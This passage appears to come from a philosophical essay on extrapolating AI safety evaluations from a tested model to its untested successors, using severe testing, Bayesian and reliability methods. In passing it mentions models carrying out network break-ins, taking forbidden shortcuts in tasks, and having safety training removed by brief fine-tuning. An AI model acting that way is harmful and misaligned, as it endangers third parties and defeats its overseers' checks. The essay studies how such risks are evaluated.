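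Mayo's other answer to Chalmers is that tests can warrant a theory piece by piece. Her main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that gravity bent their light by about the predicted amount. On Mayo's account, this was evidence for the bending but not for the whole theory, because other theories of gravity could predict the same bending. General relativity was the best-tested theory of gravity from 1920 to 1960, and physicists now remember those years as a period of stagnation.

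In the 1960s, physicists developed a framework that describes a large class of theories of gravity by ten numbers, one of which measures how much mass curves space. Each experiment narrows the possible range of one or more of these numbers and so rules out every theory that needs a value outside that range. Between 1969 and 1975, for example, researchers timed laser pulses to the moon and back to look for an effect that general relativity rules out but its rival, Brans–Dicke theory, predicts. They found no sign of it.

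These experiments could not show how gravity behaves where it is very strong. Mayo quotes the physicist Clifford Will, who regarded this as a weakness of every test within the solar system. Physicists became able to investigate strong gravity in 1974, when astronomers discovered a pulsar orbiting a companion star. Rosen's bimetric theory, which had remained viable until then, predicted that the orbit would slow down, but observations showed it speeding up. The philosopher Larry Laudan had complained that we learn nothing about gravity waves and black holes from severe tests of light-bending. Mayo answers that researchers must determine empirically, case by case, whether success in one range makes success in another likely.

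Heron 2, at ten times the compute of any Heron model so far, is in much the same position as the pulsar was before 1974. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (Smeenk, 2026) draws a related lesson from the history of these experiments. Tests in one regime, such as the weak gravity of the solar system, identify the best account only within that regime, where quite different fundamental theories may agree. Tests in several regimes can distinguish the theories if a candidate theory connects the regimes, but the reasoning is fragile when there are too few connections. General relativity's equations apply to both the solar system and the pulsar. Larkfield has no comparable theory of how skill at break-ins depends on compute. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute, are the nearest substitute.

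Chalmers also argues that scientists have to assume a theory holds in a new domain before they can explore it. Mayo replies that they can assume it hypothetically to derive predictions, or rely only on what all the viable rival theories have in common. She lets researchers use an untested hypothesis as long as their conclusions would still hold if it were false. Larkfield can apply this when deciding how well to guard the computers that will hold Heron 2. If it chooses protection that would be adequate even for a model above the threshold, the decision does not depend on the successor claim.

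Mayo and Chalmers may disagree less than their exchange suggests. Mayo notes that Chalmers, in a 2009 book, accepts that scientists can sometimes divide a theory into tested and untested parts. On that view, a claim about Heron 2 belongs with the untested parts until someone supplies evidence about the effect of scale.

### Rivals that differ only where nobody has looked

John Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, makes an argument that Mayo's reply about rigged alternatives does not answer. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests, but general relativity predicts the same results to within the precision of the measurements. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory would very probably have passed those tests despite being false, so none of them was severe, even though nobody had thought of general relativity at the time.

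Roberts generalizes this to any theory with universal laws that scientists have tested only in some region of space and time. A rival theory can add a field and match the first theory's predictions while the field is weak, but make quite different predictions once the field passes a critical level. If the field is weak throughout the tested region, the first theory will pass all its tests whether it is true or not. The rival isn't rigged in Mayo's sense, because it makes different predictions outside the region and someone could go there to check them.

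If we replace the field with compute, the recipe gives us Larkfield's version of Goodman's grue puzzle, in which Heron models become good at break-ins above a certain amount of compute. Unlike a physicist, who can't test a universal law everywhere, Larkfield can test Heron 2 as soon as it exists. But it has to make some decisions before then.

Physicists usually ignore the rivals that Roberts describes unless there is some evidence for them. Eötvös experiments compare how bodies made of different materials fall, and for some materials they have shown that any difference is below about one part in 10¹². A rival theory could still allow large differences in exotic materials or distant parts of the galaxy. A Bayesian can justify ignoring such a rival by giving it a low prior probability. Roberts argues that error statisticians can't justify ignoring it, because they need high severity against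 every alternative, however far-fetched.

Staley (2008), in *Error-statistical elimination of alternative hypotheses*, tries to give judgements of implausibility a role within error statistics. Even if he succeeds, Larkfield probably could not dismiss a sudden gain in ability as implausible, because researchers have seen abilities appear abruptly as models grew, whereas nobody has ever seen the extra field in Roberts's recipe.

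Roberts also shows that stronger claims need more assumptions. The weakest claim that the 1919 photographs could test was that certain stars appeared in slightly different places on two sets of plates. To infer that the light bent as it passed the sun, astronomers had to assume that nothing else on its way to the earth had bent it, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens. To infer that light always bends by that amount near the sun, they also had to assume that the sun was not behaving unusually that day. Roberts argues that if each assumption needs its own severe test, even the claim about light on the day of the eclipse may never pass one.

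Roberts therefore proposes to make severity relative to a stated set of background assumptions. The figures in the table above are already relative in this way, since each depends on an assumed limit on the gain from extra compute. They also illustrate a danger that Roberts sees in his proposal. Larkfield could raise the severity of its claim from 0.37 to 0.997 by lowering its assumed limit from 40 points to 20, without running another test.

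To prevent this, Roberts would take a severity figure seriously only if its background assumptions let researchers measure something they otherwise couldn't, and measure it in several independent ways. The measurements might then disagree, which would show that an assumption is wrong. For example, Larkfield could assume that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, then estimate that amount from pairs of small Heron models and again from models of another design. If the estimates disagreed, Larkfield would have to give up the assumption. If they agreed, the assumption would have passed a test it could have failed, but only at scales where Larkfield already has models.

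### Treating the training procedure as the thing tested

Mayo says that a hypothesis is generally a claim about the procedure that generated the data. This suggests one way to argue that tests of earlier models can probe claims about later ones. Larkfield could treat its training procedure as what it is testing, and each finished model as a sample of that procedure's output.

Suppose Larkfield has made ten models and none crossed the danger threshold. If the procedure produced dangerous models 26 per cent of the time, the probability of ten safe ones in a row would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05. The claim that the procedure's failure rate is below 26 per cent therefore has a severity of 0.95. The claim that the rate is below 10 per cent has a severity of only 0.65. Larkfield would need 59 models without a failure to support the claim that the rate is below 5 per cent with a severity of 0.95.

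The calculation treats the models as independent draws with a constant chance of failure. In *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), Mayo recounts Neyman's complaint against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had supposed that if a die landed on six in 150 of 1,000 throws, and nothing else was known, Neyman would expect sixes in about 15 per cent of future throws. Neyman replied that he would not infer this without a statistical model of the throws. Larkfield's calculation requires the ten models to be at least exchangeable with each other and with the next one, so that the order in which Larkfield made them carries no information.

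Steady progress breaks this assumption. Suppose the ten models scored 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48 per cent, against a threshold of 50. None reached the threshold, but the natural prediction for the next model is 53 per cent. The calculation ignores the order of the results, which is Larkfield's best evidence in this case. If the scores were exchangeable, every order would be equally probable, and a perfectly ascending one would have a chance of about 1 in 3.6 million. Exchangeability therefore fails a severe test here, and it will often fail for capabilities because developers try to make each model better than the last.

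Changes of method reduce the number of relevant models. If Larkfield introduced reinforcement learning with its eighth model, only the last three are samples of its present procedure, and three safe models support only the claim that the failure rate is below 63 per cent. Shared origins can have a similar effect. If the ten models are variants of just two base models, and variants of the same base always pass or fail together, Larkfield has in effect two samples, which support only the claim that the rate is below 78 per cent.

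The approach is more promising for retrained variants. Suppose Larkfield adapts Heron 1 for many business customers, using the same recipe each time and accepting orders as they arrive. After 59 safe versions, it can check that the next one will use the same base model, the same recipe and similar data. This is close to Mayo's radiation example, and Larkfield could severely test the claim that fewer than 5 per cent of such versions are unsafe.

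Mayo would still distinguish this from a test of the sixtieth version. In *Sensitivity and Severity*, she discusses a person who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery. The ticket will very probably lose, but the claim that it will lose has not passed a severe test, because nobody has done anything to distinguish it from the winning ticket. Similarly, nobody has checked whether the sixtieth version is one of the rare unsafe ones, which is a good reason to test it before a customer uses it. But when Larkfield is deciding whether to train a version, there is nothing to test yet, and a well-tested failure rate is a reasonable guide.

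### Arguing from a margin

Larkfield could instead argue that Heron 1 is so far below a threshold that Heron 2 is unlikely to reach it. Engineers and regulators reason in a similar way when they require a safety margin. Suppose Larkfield has tested nine successive models on planning dangerous laboratory work. Heron 1, the latest, scored 20 per cent, and the threshold is 50. The largest gain so far from one model to the next was 12 points. To reach the threshold, Heron 2 would have to gain 30 points, two and a half times as much.

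This argument allows for progress, because scores can rise from model to model even if the sizes of the steps are exchangeable. If the eight past steps and the next one are exchangeable, and there are no ties, each of the nine is equally likely to be the largest, so the next step has a 1/9 chance (about 11 per cent) of exceeding all eight past ones. An error statistician would treat this as the error rate of always predicting that the ninth step won't set a record. To lower that rate to 1 in 20, Larkfield would need 19 past steps.

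A step of 13 points would be a record, but it would leave Heron 2 at 33 per cent, below the threshold. Larkfield can't infer from exchangeability alone how much rarer a 30-point step is than a 13-point one. If the chance of exceeding a given size halves whenever that size doubles, the probability that a ninth step is at least 2.5 times the largest of the first eight is 1/9 × 1/2.5, or about 4 per cent. If the steps follow an exponential distribution, in which large values become rare more quickly, the probability is about 1 per cent. Eight steps are too few to show which assumption is better.

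This argument can also fail when progress is steady. In the formula for capability that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, equal gains in capability change the score only slightly when it is near zero and much more when it is near 50 per cent. Suppose the last three models scored 2, 8 and 20 per cent on tasks of equal difficulty. Measured by the formula's term a(θ − b), the rise from 2 to 8 was a gain of 1.45, and the rise from 8 to 20 was a gain of 1.06. A rise from 20 to 50 would need a gain of 1.39. Heron 2 could therefore cross the threshold with a smaller gain in capability than Larkfield achieved between the first two models, even though the score would rise by 30 percentage points, compared with 12 for the previous model.

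A change of method may also make the next step unlike the earlier ones. If each of the eight past steps came from doubling the compute, the plan for Heron 2 combines more than three such steps. Three steps of 12 points would take the score from 20 to 56. The margin argument is even weaker for Kestrel, because the past steps give no evidence of how a change of architecture affects the score.

Larkfield could make the next step more like the earlier ones by pausing Heron 2's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations to test a checkpoint, and again after each further doubling. It would have to post-train each checkpoint before comparing its score with those of finished models, which takes time and money. Even then, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run may differ from a finished model trained with the same compute. An abrupt gain could still surprise Larkfield, but the company would find out after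 doubling the compute instead of after multiplying it by ten.

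## How a Bayesian carries a result from one model to another

An error statistician will not accept Larkfield's claim about Heron 2 until someone has severely tested the premise that links it to Heron 1. A Bayesian can start from a weaker premise, that claims about the two models are *probabilistically dependent*, meaning that learning that one is true changes the probability of the other. If so, Heron 1's result is evidence about Heron 2 even before anyone tests Heron 2.

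### A calculation with two models

Bayes' theorem, with its denominator written out, is

p(H | E) = p(E | H) p(H) / [p(E | H) p(H) + p(E | not-H) p(not-H)].

Suppose Larkfield gives the claim that Heron 1 is safe a prior probability of 0.5, a choice that a critic of Bayesian methods would want it to defend. A safe model passes Larkfield's test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. Heron 1 passes, so the probability that it is safe rises to

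(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

Larkfield also assigns a probability of 0.8 to Heron 2 sharing Heron 1's status, safe or unsafe. Otherwise, Heron 2 has an even chance of being safe. Heron 2's probability of being safe is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.82, up from 0.5 before the test. If Larkfield lowers the 0.8 to 0.4, the result is about 0.66.

A Bayesian can answer the objection that Heron 1 would have passed even if Heron 2 were going to be unsafe by considering how probable a pass is if Heron 2 will be unsafe. With a link of 0.8, a pass has a probability of 0.87 if Heron 2 will be safe and 0.19 if it won't, so the pass is 4.7 times as probable if the claim is true. With a link of 0.4, it is only twice as probable. For the claim about Heron 1 itself, the ratio is 9.5. The pass is therefore weaker evidence about Heron 2 than about Heron 1, but it is still evidence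 unless the link is zero.

Larkfield, however, learned nothing about the link from the pass. A pass had a probability of 0.525 whether the link was 0.8 or 0.4, so if Larkfield was undecided between those figures before the test, it should be just as undecided after it. Even if further tests made Larkfield certain that Heron 1 was safe, the probability that Heron 2 was safe would still depend on the link. It would be 0.9 if the link was 0.8, and 0.7 if the link was 0.4.

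Larkfield can learn how strong the link is from earlier pairs of models, if it has tested both models in each pair. With a link of 0.8, two successive models have the same status 90 per cent of the time, and with a link of 0.4, 70 per cent of the time. Suppose Larkfield starts out undecided between these two links and finds that the models matched in all five earlier pairs. The probability of the stronger link rises from 0.5 to 0.78, but the probability that Heron 2 will be safe rises only from 0.74 to 0.79. A mismatch would have been more informative, because it is three times as probable with the weaker link, so one mismatch cancels slightly more than four matches.

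### Estimating how much models vary

A *hierarchical model* extends this reasoning to several generations and to quantities that vary by degree. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that engineers have proposed for safety-critical systems, such as those in the nuclear industry. Each system has its own unknown failure rate, and the model treats these rates as independent draws from a single distribution. The shape of that distribution is also unknown, so it gets its own prior. Assessors then use failure records from older systems to estimate what failure rates the development process tends to produce, and they treat a new system's rate as one more draw from the same distribution.

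Suppose Larkfield has measured the break-in skill of four successive models, ending with Heron 1, each made with ten times the compute of the one before. The scores rise steadily, so Larkfield models the gain from one model to the next. On the scale of a(θ − b), the term in the capability formula, Heron 1's success rate of 10 per cent is −2.2 and the threshold of 50 per cent is 0, so Heron 2 would need a gain of 2.2 to reach it. The three past gains were 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Larkfield assumes that every gain, including the next one, comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, and it ignores measurement error to keep the calculation simple.

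The past gains have an average of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, but three gains give only a rough estimate of how much gains vary. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9. A hierarchical model averages over these possibilities and gives a 6 per cent probability of crossing the threshold, which requires a gain of 2.2. If Larkfield treated the average and standard deviation as exact, the probability would be only about 0.1 per cent, because 2.2 is three standard deviations above the average.

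Even that figure depends on the prior. It comes from a common prior that makes every order of magnitude of the standard deviation equally probable. Another common prior, which makes every value of the standard deviation equally probable, gives 16 per cent.

| What Larkfield has to go on | Equal weight to each order of magnitude | Equal weight to each value |
|---|---|---|
| Three past gains | 6 per cent | 16 per cent |
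| Ten past gains with the same average and standard deviation | 0.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Exact knowledge of the distribution | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

With ten gains, the choice of prior matters much less. But Larkfield would need eleven models made in much the same way, and few developers are likely to keep their methods stable for that long. The estimate also covers only the kinds of variation found in the past gains, so the 6 per cent does not apply to Kestrel.

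Littlewood and colleagues see two drawbacks in hierarchical models. Assessors have to state a prior for the shape of the distribution, which is hard when the evidence comes from several systems whose relationships are uncertain. They also have to show that the older systems are similar enough to the new one, which is especially hard with software.

### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

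Littlewood and colleagues therefore developed a method that requires fewer beliefs from the assessor. It applies when an organisation replaces an old system, A, with a new one, B, that does the same job, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, in the same surroundings. The assessor states her confidence, c, that B is no worse than A, along with any beliefs about A that she can defend. Many priors are consistent with these few beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* finds the one that gives the highest expected probability that B will fail when needed.

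Suppose the assessor knows that A fails once in 1,000 demands. The worst case for B is then

1 − c(1 − 0.001).

If she is certain that B is no worse than A, her worst-case probability that B fails is 0.001, the same as for A. If she is 90 per cent confident, it is about 0.10, because B might fail every time if she is wrong. If she is also only 99 per cent confident that A's probability of failure is no higher than 0.001, the worst case for B rises to 0.11.

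With the same beliefs, just 10 demands on B without a failure lower the worst case from 0.11 to 0.005, and 1,000 lower it to 0.00104. Further successful demands never bring it below 0.001, because a system exactly as good as A still counts as "no worse" than A, and the assessor's beliefs don't imply that B is better. She can get below 0.001 only if she has grounds for thinking that A may be much better than that. For example, if she gives A an even chance of having no faults, 10,000 successful demands lower the worst case for B to 0.000037.

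Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the probability distribution for A as the prior for B, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. Before any tests of B, this is the most pessimistic prior open to her, but it becomes too optimistic once B starts passing tests. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 successful demands is 0.000026, whereas reusing A's distribution gives 0.000009. The estimates differ because B could be mediocre in cases where A would be terrible, and successes take much longer to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

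Larkfield can't use this method for its claim about break-ins, because it expects Heron 2 to be better at them than Heron 1, and therefore less safe. The method fits the claim about forbidden shortcuts better. In the comparison of nine product families, the newer model misbehaved less in only five. If Larkfield therefore set c at 5/9, and Heron 1 takes shortcuts in 1 per cent of tasks, the worst expected rate for Heron 2 would be 45 per cent. Nobody expects a rate that high, but a belief in improvement alone does not rule it out. If Larkfield could show that even a worse Heron 2 would stay below 10 per cent, the worst expected rate would fall to 5 per cent.

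A follow-up paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), examines what happens as the old system's record grows. If the chance that B is an improvement does not depend on how reliable A is, A's successes do not change the assessor's confidence in the improvement, just as Heron 1's pass left the link at 0.8.

A longer record for A can also reduce the confidence an assessor may place in B. In one of their cases, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that B is no worse than A, and wants to claim that B fails less than once in 100 million uses. A's successes increase the confidence she may have in this claim up to about 460 million uses, and reduce it after that. A record that long makes it very probable that A is almost perfect, and her stated beliefs are consistent with B being worse than A in exactly that case. To avoid this, she would need evidence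 about how the two systems' reliabilities are related.

An international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, avoids such questions by accepting a record of past use only from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. But people can be too confident that old evidence still applies. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

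Zhao, who worked on both papers, has since applied ideas from software reliability to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). Zhao recommends that a claim name the version it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a customer-support system, these include changes to the model's weights, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its customers and the way testers score it. By this standard, a claim about Heron 1 would lapse when Heron 2 replaced it. Zhao is proposing a research agenda and has not yet validated the method as a whole.

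### Experiments on stand-ins for black holes

Physicists studying black holes have a harder version of Larkfield's problem, because they can't test the system they want to know about. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit radiation, but the radiation would be far too faint to detect. In 1981, William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves can't escape upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole, and the equations for the two cases have the same form. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the sonic counterpart of Hawking radiation in one of these "dumb holes", made from a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas cooled until its atoms behave as a single quantum system.

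In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) argue that matching equations are not enough for such a result to confirm anything about black holes. If the assumptions behind the fluid model are unrelated to those behind the black hole model, a success in the laboratory leaves the probability of Hawking radiation unchanged.

The evidence carries over only through an assumption, X, that the two models share. Both derivations involve waves of such high frequency that the underlying theories may no longer apply. X says that whatever happens at those frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. Theoretical work by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gives X some support. A laboratory detection makes X more probable, and X makes the model of the black hole more probable. Dardashti and colleagues prove that the detection therefore confirms the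 model of the black hole, provided that X is neither certain nor impossible beforehand and that each step in the reasoning raises the probability of the next.

They also prove that this confirmation has a limit. As physicists add successful experiments on different kinds of fluid, the total increase in the probability of the black-hole model approaches

(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀),

where x is the prior probability of X, and m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that the black-hole model is right if X is true and if it is false. If x is 0.6 and the difference between m₁ and m₀ is 0.8, no amount of laboratory work can add more than 0.32. In the examples they plot, three or four experiments come close to the limit when x is above one half. Larkfield's calculation has the same structure, with "Heron 1 is safe" in the place of X. The formula gives a largest increase of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, which is why the probability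 for Heron 2 could not rise above 0.9.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the whole approach begs the question. They argue that dumb holes can support the claim that anything our current theory describes accurately will emit this radiation. But the claim that real black holes emit it also requires that the theory describe them accurately, which is what physicists hoped to find out by detecting the radiation.

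Crowther and colleagues think the Bayesian version has the same fault in a weaker form, because Dardashti and colleagues already assume that black holes may belong with the fluids when they make the black-hole model depend on X. Crowther and colleagues question whether anyone is entitled to draw that connection at all, not how strong it should be. They object that physicists could otherwise become ever more certain about black holes without observing one.

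Their example comes from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist thinks that any system organised in the right way is conscious, even one made of the population of China. A dualist gives this thesis a probability of 0.01. Each time the two observe a conscious human, the thesis seems to gain a little support, and with it the claim that the population of China is conscious. The dualist objects that observing humans can't settle the matter.

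The dualist is right, but a Bayesian can explain why without giving up the method. Dualists also expect humans to be conscious, so observing a conscious human is about equally probable whether functionalism is true or false, and Bayes' theorem then gives almost no change in the probability of functionalism. The laboratory detection, by contrast, supports X if the detection would have been less probable had X been false. The charge of circularity is also weaker than it seems, because refusing to connect X with black holes amounts to assuming that the two are completely independent, which is itself a strong claim about black holes. In a related point, Evans and Thébault's *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) compares the circularity to the one Hume found in all induction.

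*Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, a conference abstract from 2022, disputes this comparison, which it describes as the claim that reasoning from fluids to black holes is no different in principle from reasoning from today's experiments to tomorrow's. One practical difference is that experimenters have often predicted tomorrow's results from today's and then checked them, but nobody has ever checked a prediction about black-hole radiation that came from a fluid. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, defend the middle position that these experiments are ordinary arguments from analogy and can confirm claims about black holes for the same reasons that other good analogies do.

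Larkfield is better off than the physicists because it can compare the stand-in with its target for every earlier pair of models, and Crowther and colleagues accept that a stand-in can provide evidence when scientists can make this comparison. Larkfield can check what each predecessor's result would have led it to expect against how the successor turned out. Such a record would give the 0.8 some basis. But every model in it used at most 10²⁵ operations of compute, and Heron 2 will use 10²⁶. To use the record for Heron 2, Larkfield needs a reason to think that the link between successive models does not change with scale.

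## The material theory of induction and the facts that license extrapolation

On John Norton's account, only a fact about the models could justify extrapolating from tested models to untested ones. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) compares two inferences. In the first, some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. In the second, some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists trust the first kind of inference so much that textbooks give the melting points of elements from measurements on a few samples, but nobody should trust the second.

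The rule "some A's are B, so all A's are B" can't explain the difference, because both inferences follow it. Norton explains it by facts about the materials. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, and this fact licenses the inference about bismuth. No such fact licenses the inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

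This licence is limited, because some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who generalises from one sample takes a small risk. The licence also covers only certain properties, which do not include the shape of a piece of bismuth. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, illustrates this with Marie Curie, who concluded from a tiny sample of radium chloride that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. She could also have described her sample as a crystal in Paris, or a crystal prepared by Curie, but neither description would have supported a generalisation. She knew which property to choose because of more than a century of work by crystallographers.

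### Why Norton rejects universal rules

Norton argues that no rule of induction can be both universal and reliable. We can't repair the rule "some A's are B, so all A's are B" just by restricting it to uniform things, because samples of bismuth, for example, are uniform in some respects and not in others. Unless we mention chemistry, we can only say that the samples must be uniform in whatever respects make the rule work, which is circular.

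He makes the same objection to the rule that we should choose the simplest curve that fits the data. Suppose the model before Heron 1 was made with a tenth of the compute and succeeded in 2 per cent of the break-ins, while Heron 1 succeeded in 10 per cent. Larkfield could draw a straight line through the two scores on a graph where each tenfold increase in compute has the same width, and the line would reach 18 per cent at Heron 2. With compute on an ordinary scale, a straight line would reach 90 per cent. Both lines are straight and fit the scores exactly, but only the first stays below the threshold of 50. Scientists choose between such graphs using what they know about the process, as when they fit exponential curves to growth.

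Norton thinks that severe tests and Bayesian calculations also depend on local facts, and he sees a practical advantage in stating them. If Larkfield relies on a stated fact about Heron models, it can look for evidence of that fact and correct the statement if it is wrong, whereas it can hardly estimate how often a rule such as "trends continue" fails.

Norton holds that an inference is good if its licensing fact is true, whether or not anyone knows that fact. But to know that the inference is good, we have to know the fact. Scientists often know too little to establish a licensing fact, so they assume it provisionally, which Norton calls taking on an evidential debt. Larkfield can do this too, but it may have to decide whether to train Heron 2 before it can establish the fact it assumed.

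### Licensing facts for each kind of successor

The nearest counterpart of "it is bismuth" is "it has the same weights". A copy of Heron 1 on another computer performs the same calculations, so a test of one copy is a test of them all, apart from rounding differences and randomness in generating text, provided that the copies run with the same instructions and tools. This fact is well established, but it doesn't extend to Heron 1's successors.

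A later checkpoint has slightly different weights. For any given input, a small enough change in the weights makes only a small change in the probabilities of a model's outputs. That is a mathematical fact about these networks, but Larkfield can't use it to work out how small the change in weights must be. Training on a few hundred examples can remove a model's safety training, so even a short period of training can change its behaviour significantly if the examples are of a new kind. Larkfield has a good licence to extrapolate to a checkpoint saved after another hour of the same training. To extrapolate to one saved after two weeks of post-training, it would need some evidence of how fast Heron 1's behaviour was changing.

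Heron Desk, the customer service version, shares Heron 1's base model and therefore its pretraining data. Even thorough tests of that base model would not give Larkfield a reliable upper bound on what any variant could do. The bound would hold if post-training only brought out or hid abilities that the base model already has. But post-training produced much of the progress in AI during 2025, so it either adds abilities or brings out many that testers would have missed in the base models. Shared pretraining better supports a lower bound on abilities, since brief retraining usually leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. It gives little support to claims about propensities, which retraining can easily change.

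Heron 2 will share Heron 1's design and training method, and perhaps much of its data, but none of its trained weights. The phrase "made by the same method" may be more like "wax" than "bismuth", in that it covers things that differ in the respect that matters. To extrapolate, Larkfield needs a fact about how models made this way change with scale. The best candidates are scaling laws for training loss, but these would license a claim about break-ins only if some further fact connected loss with skill at break-ins.

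To extrapolate to Kestrel, which has a new architecture, Larkfield would need to know what mechanism produces skill at break-ins and whether Kestrel will have it. Chemists have this kind of knowledge about bismuth. *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (Norton, 2009) explains that samples of an element have the same properties because they contain the same type of atom, arranged in the same way. Chemists can also tell from this when samples will differ, because the atoms of an element like sulphur can be arranged in several ways. Larkfield has no comparable account of break-ins.

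### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose Larkfield's proposed licensing fact is that Heron 1 and Heron 2 carry out break-ins by the same mechanism. To check this, Larkfield would apparently have to study how Heron 2 carries out break-ins, and by then it could count how many succeed. Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. To use one system as a guide to another, we need to know that they are alike in the relevant respects, but if we can learn this only by studying the second system thoroughly, we no longer need the first.

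Steel answers that limited knowledge of the second system can be enough. In *comparative process tracing*, researchers work out the steps of a mechanism in the system they can study, then compare the two systems only at the steps where an important difference is likely. They can often skip the early steps, because a difference there would matter only if it also affected a later step.

His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, while mice are highly resistant. Researchers can't ethically feed it to people to find out whether they respond more like rats or mice. But liver enzymes in all three species turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and mice have another enzyme that neutralises this compound efficiently. Rats and humans have much less of this protection, so the rat is the better guide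 to humans. Researchers could make this comparison with liver tissue in a laboratory, without first finding out how often aflatoxin causes cancer in humans.

Humans might still differ from rats at a step that nobody compared. Steel's method relies on knowing where species are likely to differ, which biologists have learned by studying many chemicals in many animals. In Norton's terms, this knowledge supplies the facts that license the extrapolation. Larkfield has far fewer pairs of models from which to learn where a successor is likely to differ.

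### What Larkfield could trace before training ends

Before training begins, Heron 2 is only a plan. Larkfield can compare the planned design, data and method with Heron 1's and train small pilot models. These checks may reveal a reason to expect a difference, but Larkfield has nothing that corresponds to the human liver tissue until training produces checkpoints, each of which is a working model.

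Suppose Larkfield divides each of the 40 break-ins into three steps. Heron 1 found a flaw in 32 of the networks, used the flaw to get into 16 of them, and reached the target machine in 4. Its failure rate was highest at the last step, where it failed in 12 of the 16 networks it had entered. To succeed in 20 break-ins, Heron 2 must complete every step at least 20 times. Testers could therefore place a checkpoint of Heron 2 inside each network, with the earlier steps already done, and count how often it reaches the target. If it reached the target in only 12 of the 40, it would probably complete fewer than 20 break-ins from the beginning, however good it is at finding flaws. Testers might learn less from whole break-ins, because an unfinished model may fail at the first step for reasons that post-training will remove.

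The comparison with aflatoxin is imperfect, because an adult's liver already contains the enzymes that matter, while a checkpoint may lack a mechanism that develops later in training. Larkfield cannot infer the score at 10²⁶ operations from a score of 12 at 2 × 10²⁵ alone. Heron 2 might also avoid the last step, for instance by taking the files from a backup instead of the target machine. Larkfield still needs a licensing fact, but a narrower one, about how quickly models improve at one step and whether they can avoid it. It can begin to test that fact on small models and early checkpoints.

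### Whether the licensing facts need licences of their own

Larkfield would learn any such fact by induction, and on Norton's theory this induction needs a licensing fact too. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argues that the facts behind good local inductions must include general principles, and that justifying these principles brings back the usual problem of induction. Thomas Kelly, whose objection Norton quotes, asks how anyone could have made a first induction, since a person who knew only her own observations and their deductive consequences would have no general fact to license it.

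Norton replies that a regress of facts is less troubling than a regress of rules. Defending one rule of induction by another soon requires imagining rules about rules about rules, which no scientist uses. But chemists can explain why they think samples of an element agree by citing ordinary facts about atoms, and then the experiments that revealed those facts.

Norton also denies that support always runs upwards from observations to more general claims. In the epilogue to *The Material Theory of Induction*, he compares science to a system of arches. Builders cannot make an arch by piling up stones, because the upper stones need scaffolding until other stones hold them in place. Similarly, scientists begin with unsupported hypotheses, use them to license inductions, and must later find support for them.

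Norton (2026), in *Reply by the Author*, gives an example from astronomy. An astronomer with observations of the planets can assume that their orbits are ellipses and infer that the sun attracts them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, or assume the force law and infer the ellipses. The two claims support each other, but Kepler's study of the planets' motions independently supports the ellipses, and his third law independently supports the force law.

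Norton's answer works better for chemistry than for Larkfield. He accepts that no simple proof shows a mature science to be secure, and that scientists have to check it part by part. He takes the science's long survival as evidence that it is secure, because anyone who found an unsupported part could become famous by replacing it. Claims about how AI models change with scale have been open to such challenges for much less time.

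Larkfield could also reason in a circle. It might believe that skill at break-ins rises smoothly with compute because its scores do, and trust the scores because they rise smoothly. Its testers might improve the prompts and retest whenever a score falls below the curve. Neither belief would then have any support apart from the other. Larkfield would need an independent check on its prompts, such as a trial on a model with known abilities.

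Worrall would replace induction with a sophisticated form of *hypothetico-deduction*, in which scientists deduce predictions from a hypothesis and compare them with what they observe. The simple form of this method treats evidence as support for too many claims. For example, the hypothesis "Heron 1 and Heron 2 are both poor at break-ins" implies Heron 1's low score, but that score alone is no reason to believe that Heron 2 is poor at break-ins. Norton argues that every successful attempt to exclude such cases depends on facts about how the parts of the hypothesis are related. On either view, Larkfield has roughly the same task, which is to state how it thinks skill at break-ins changes with scale and then find evidence that could show it to be wrong.

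### Whether facts are enough

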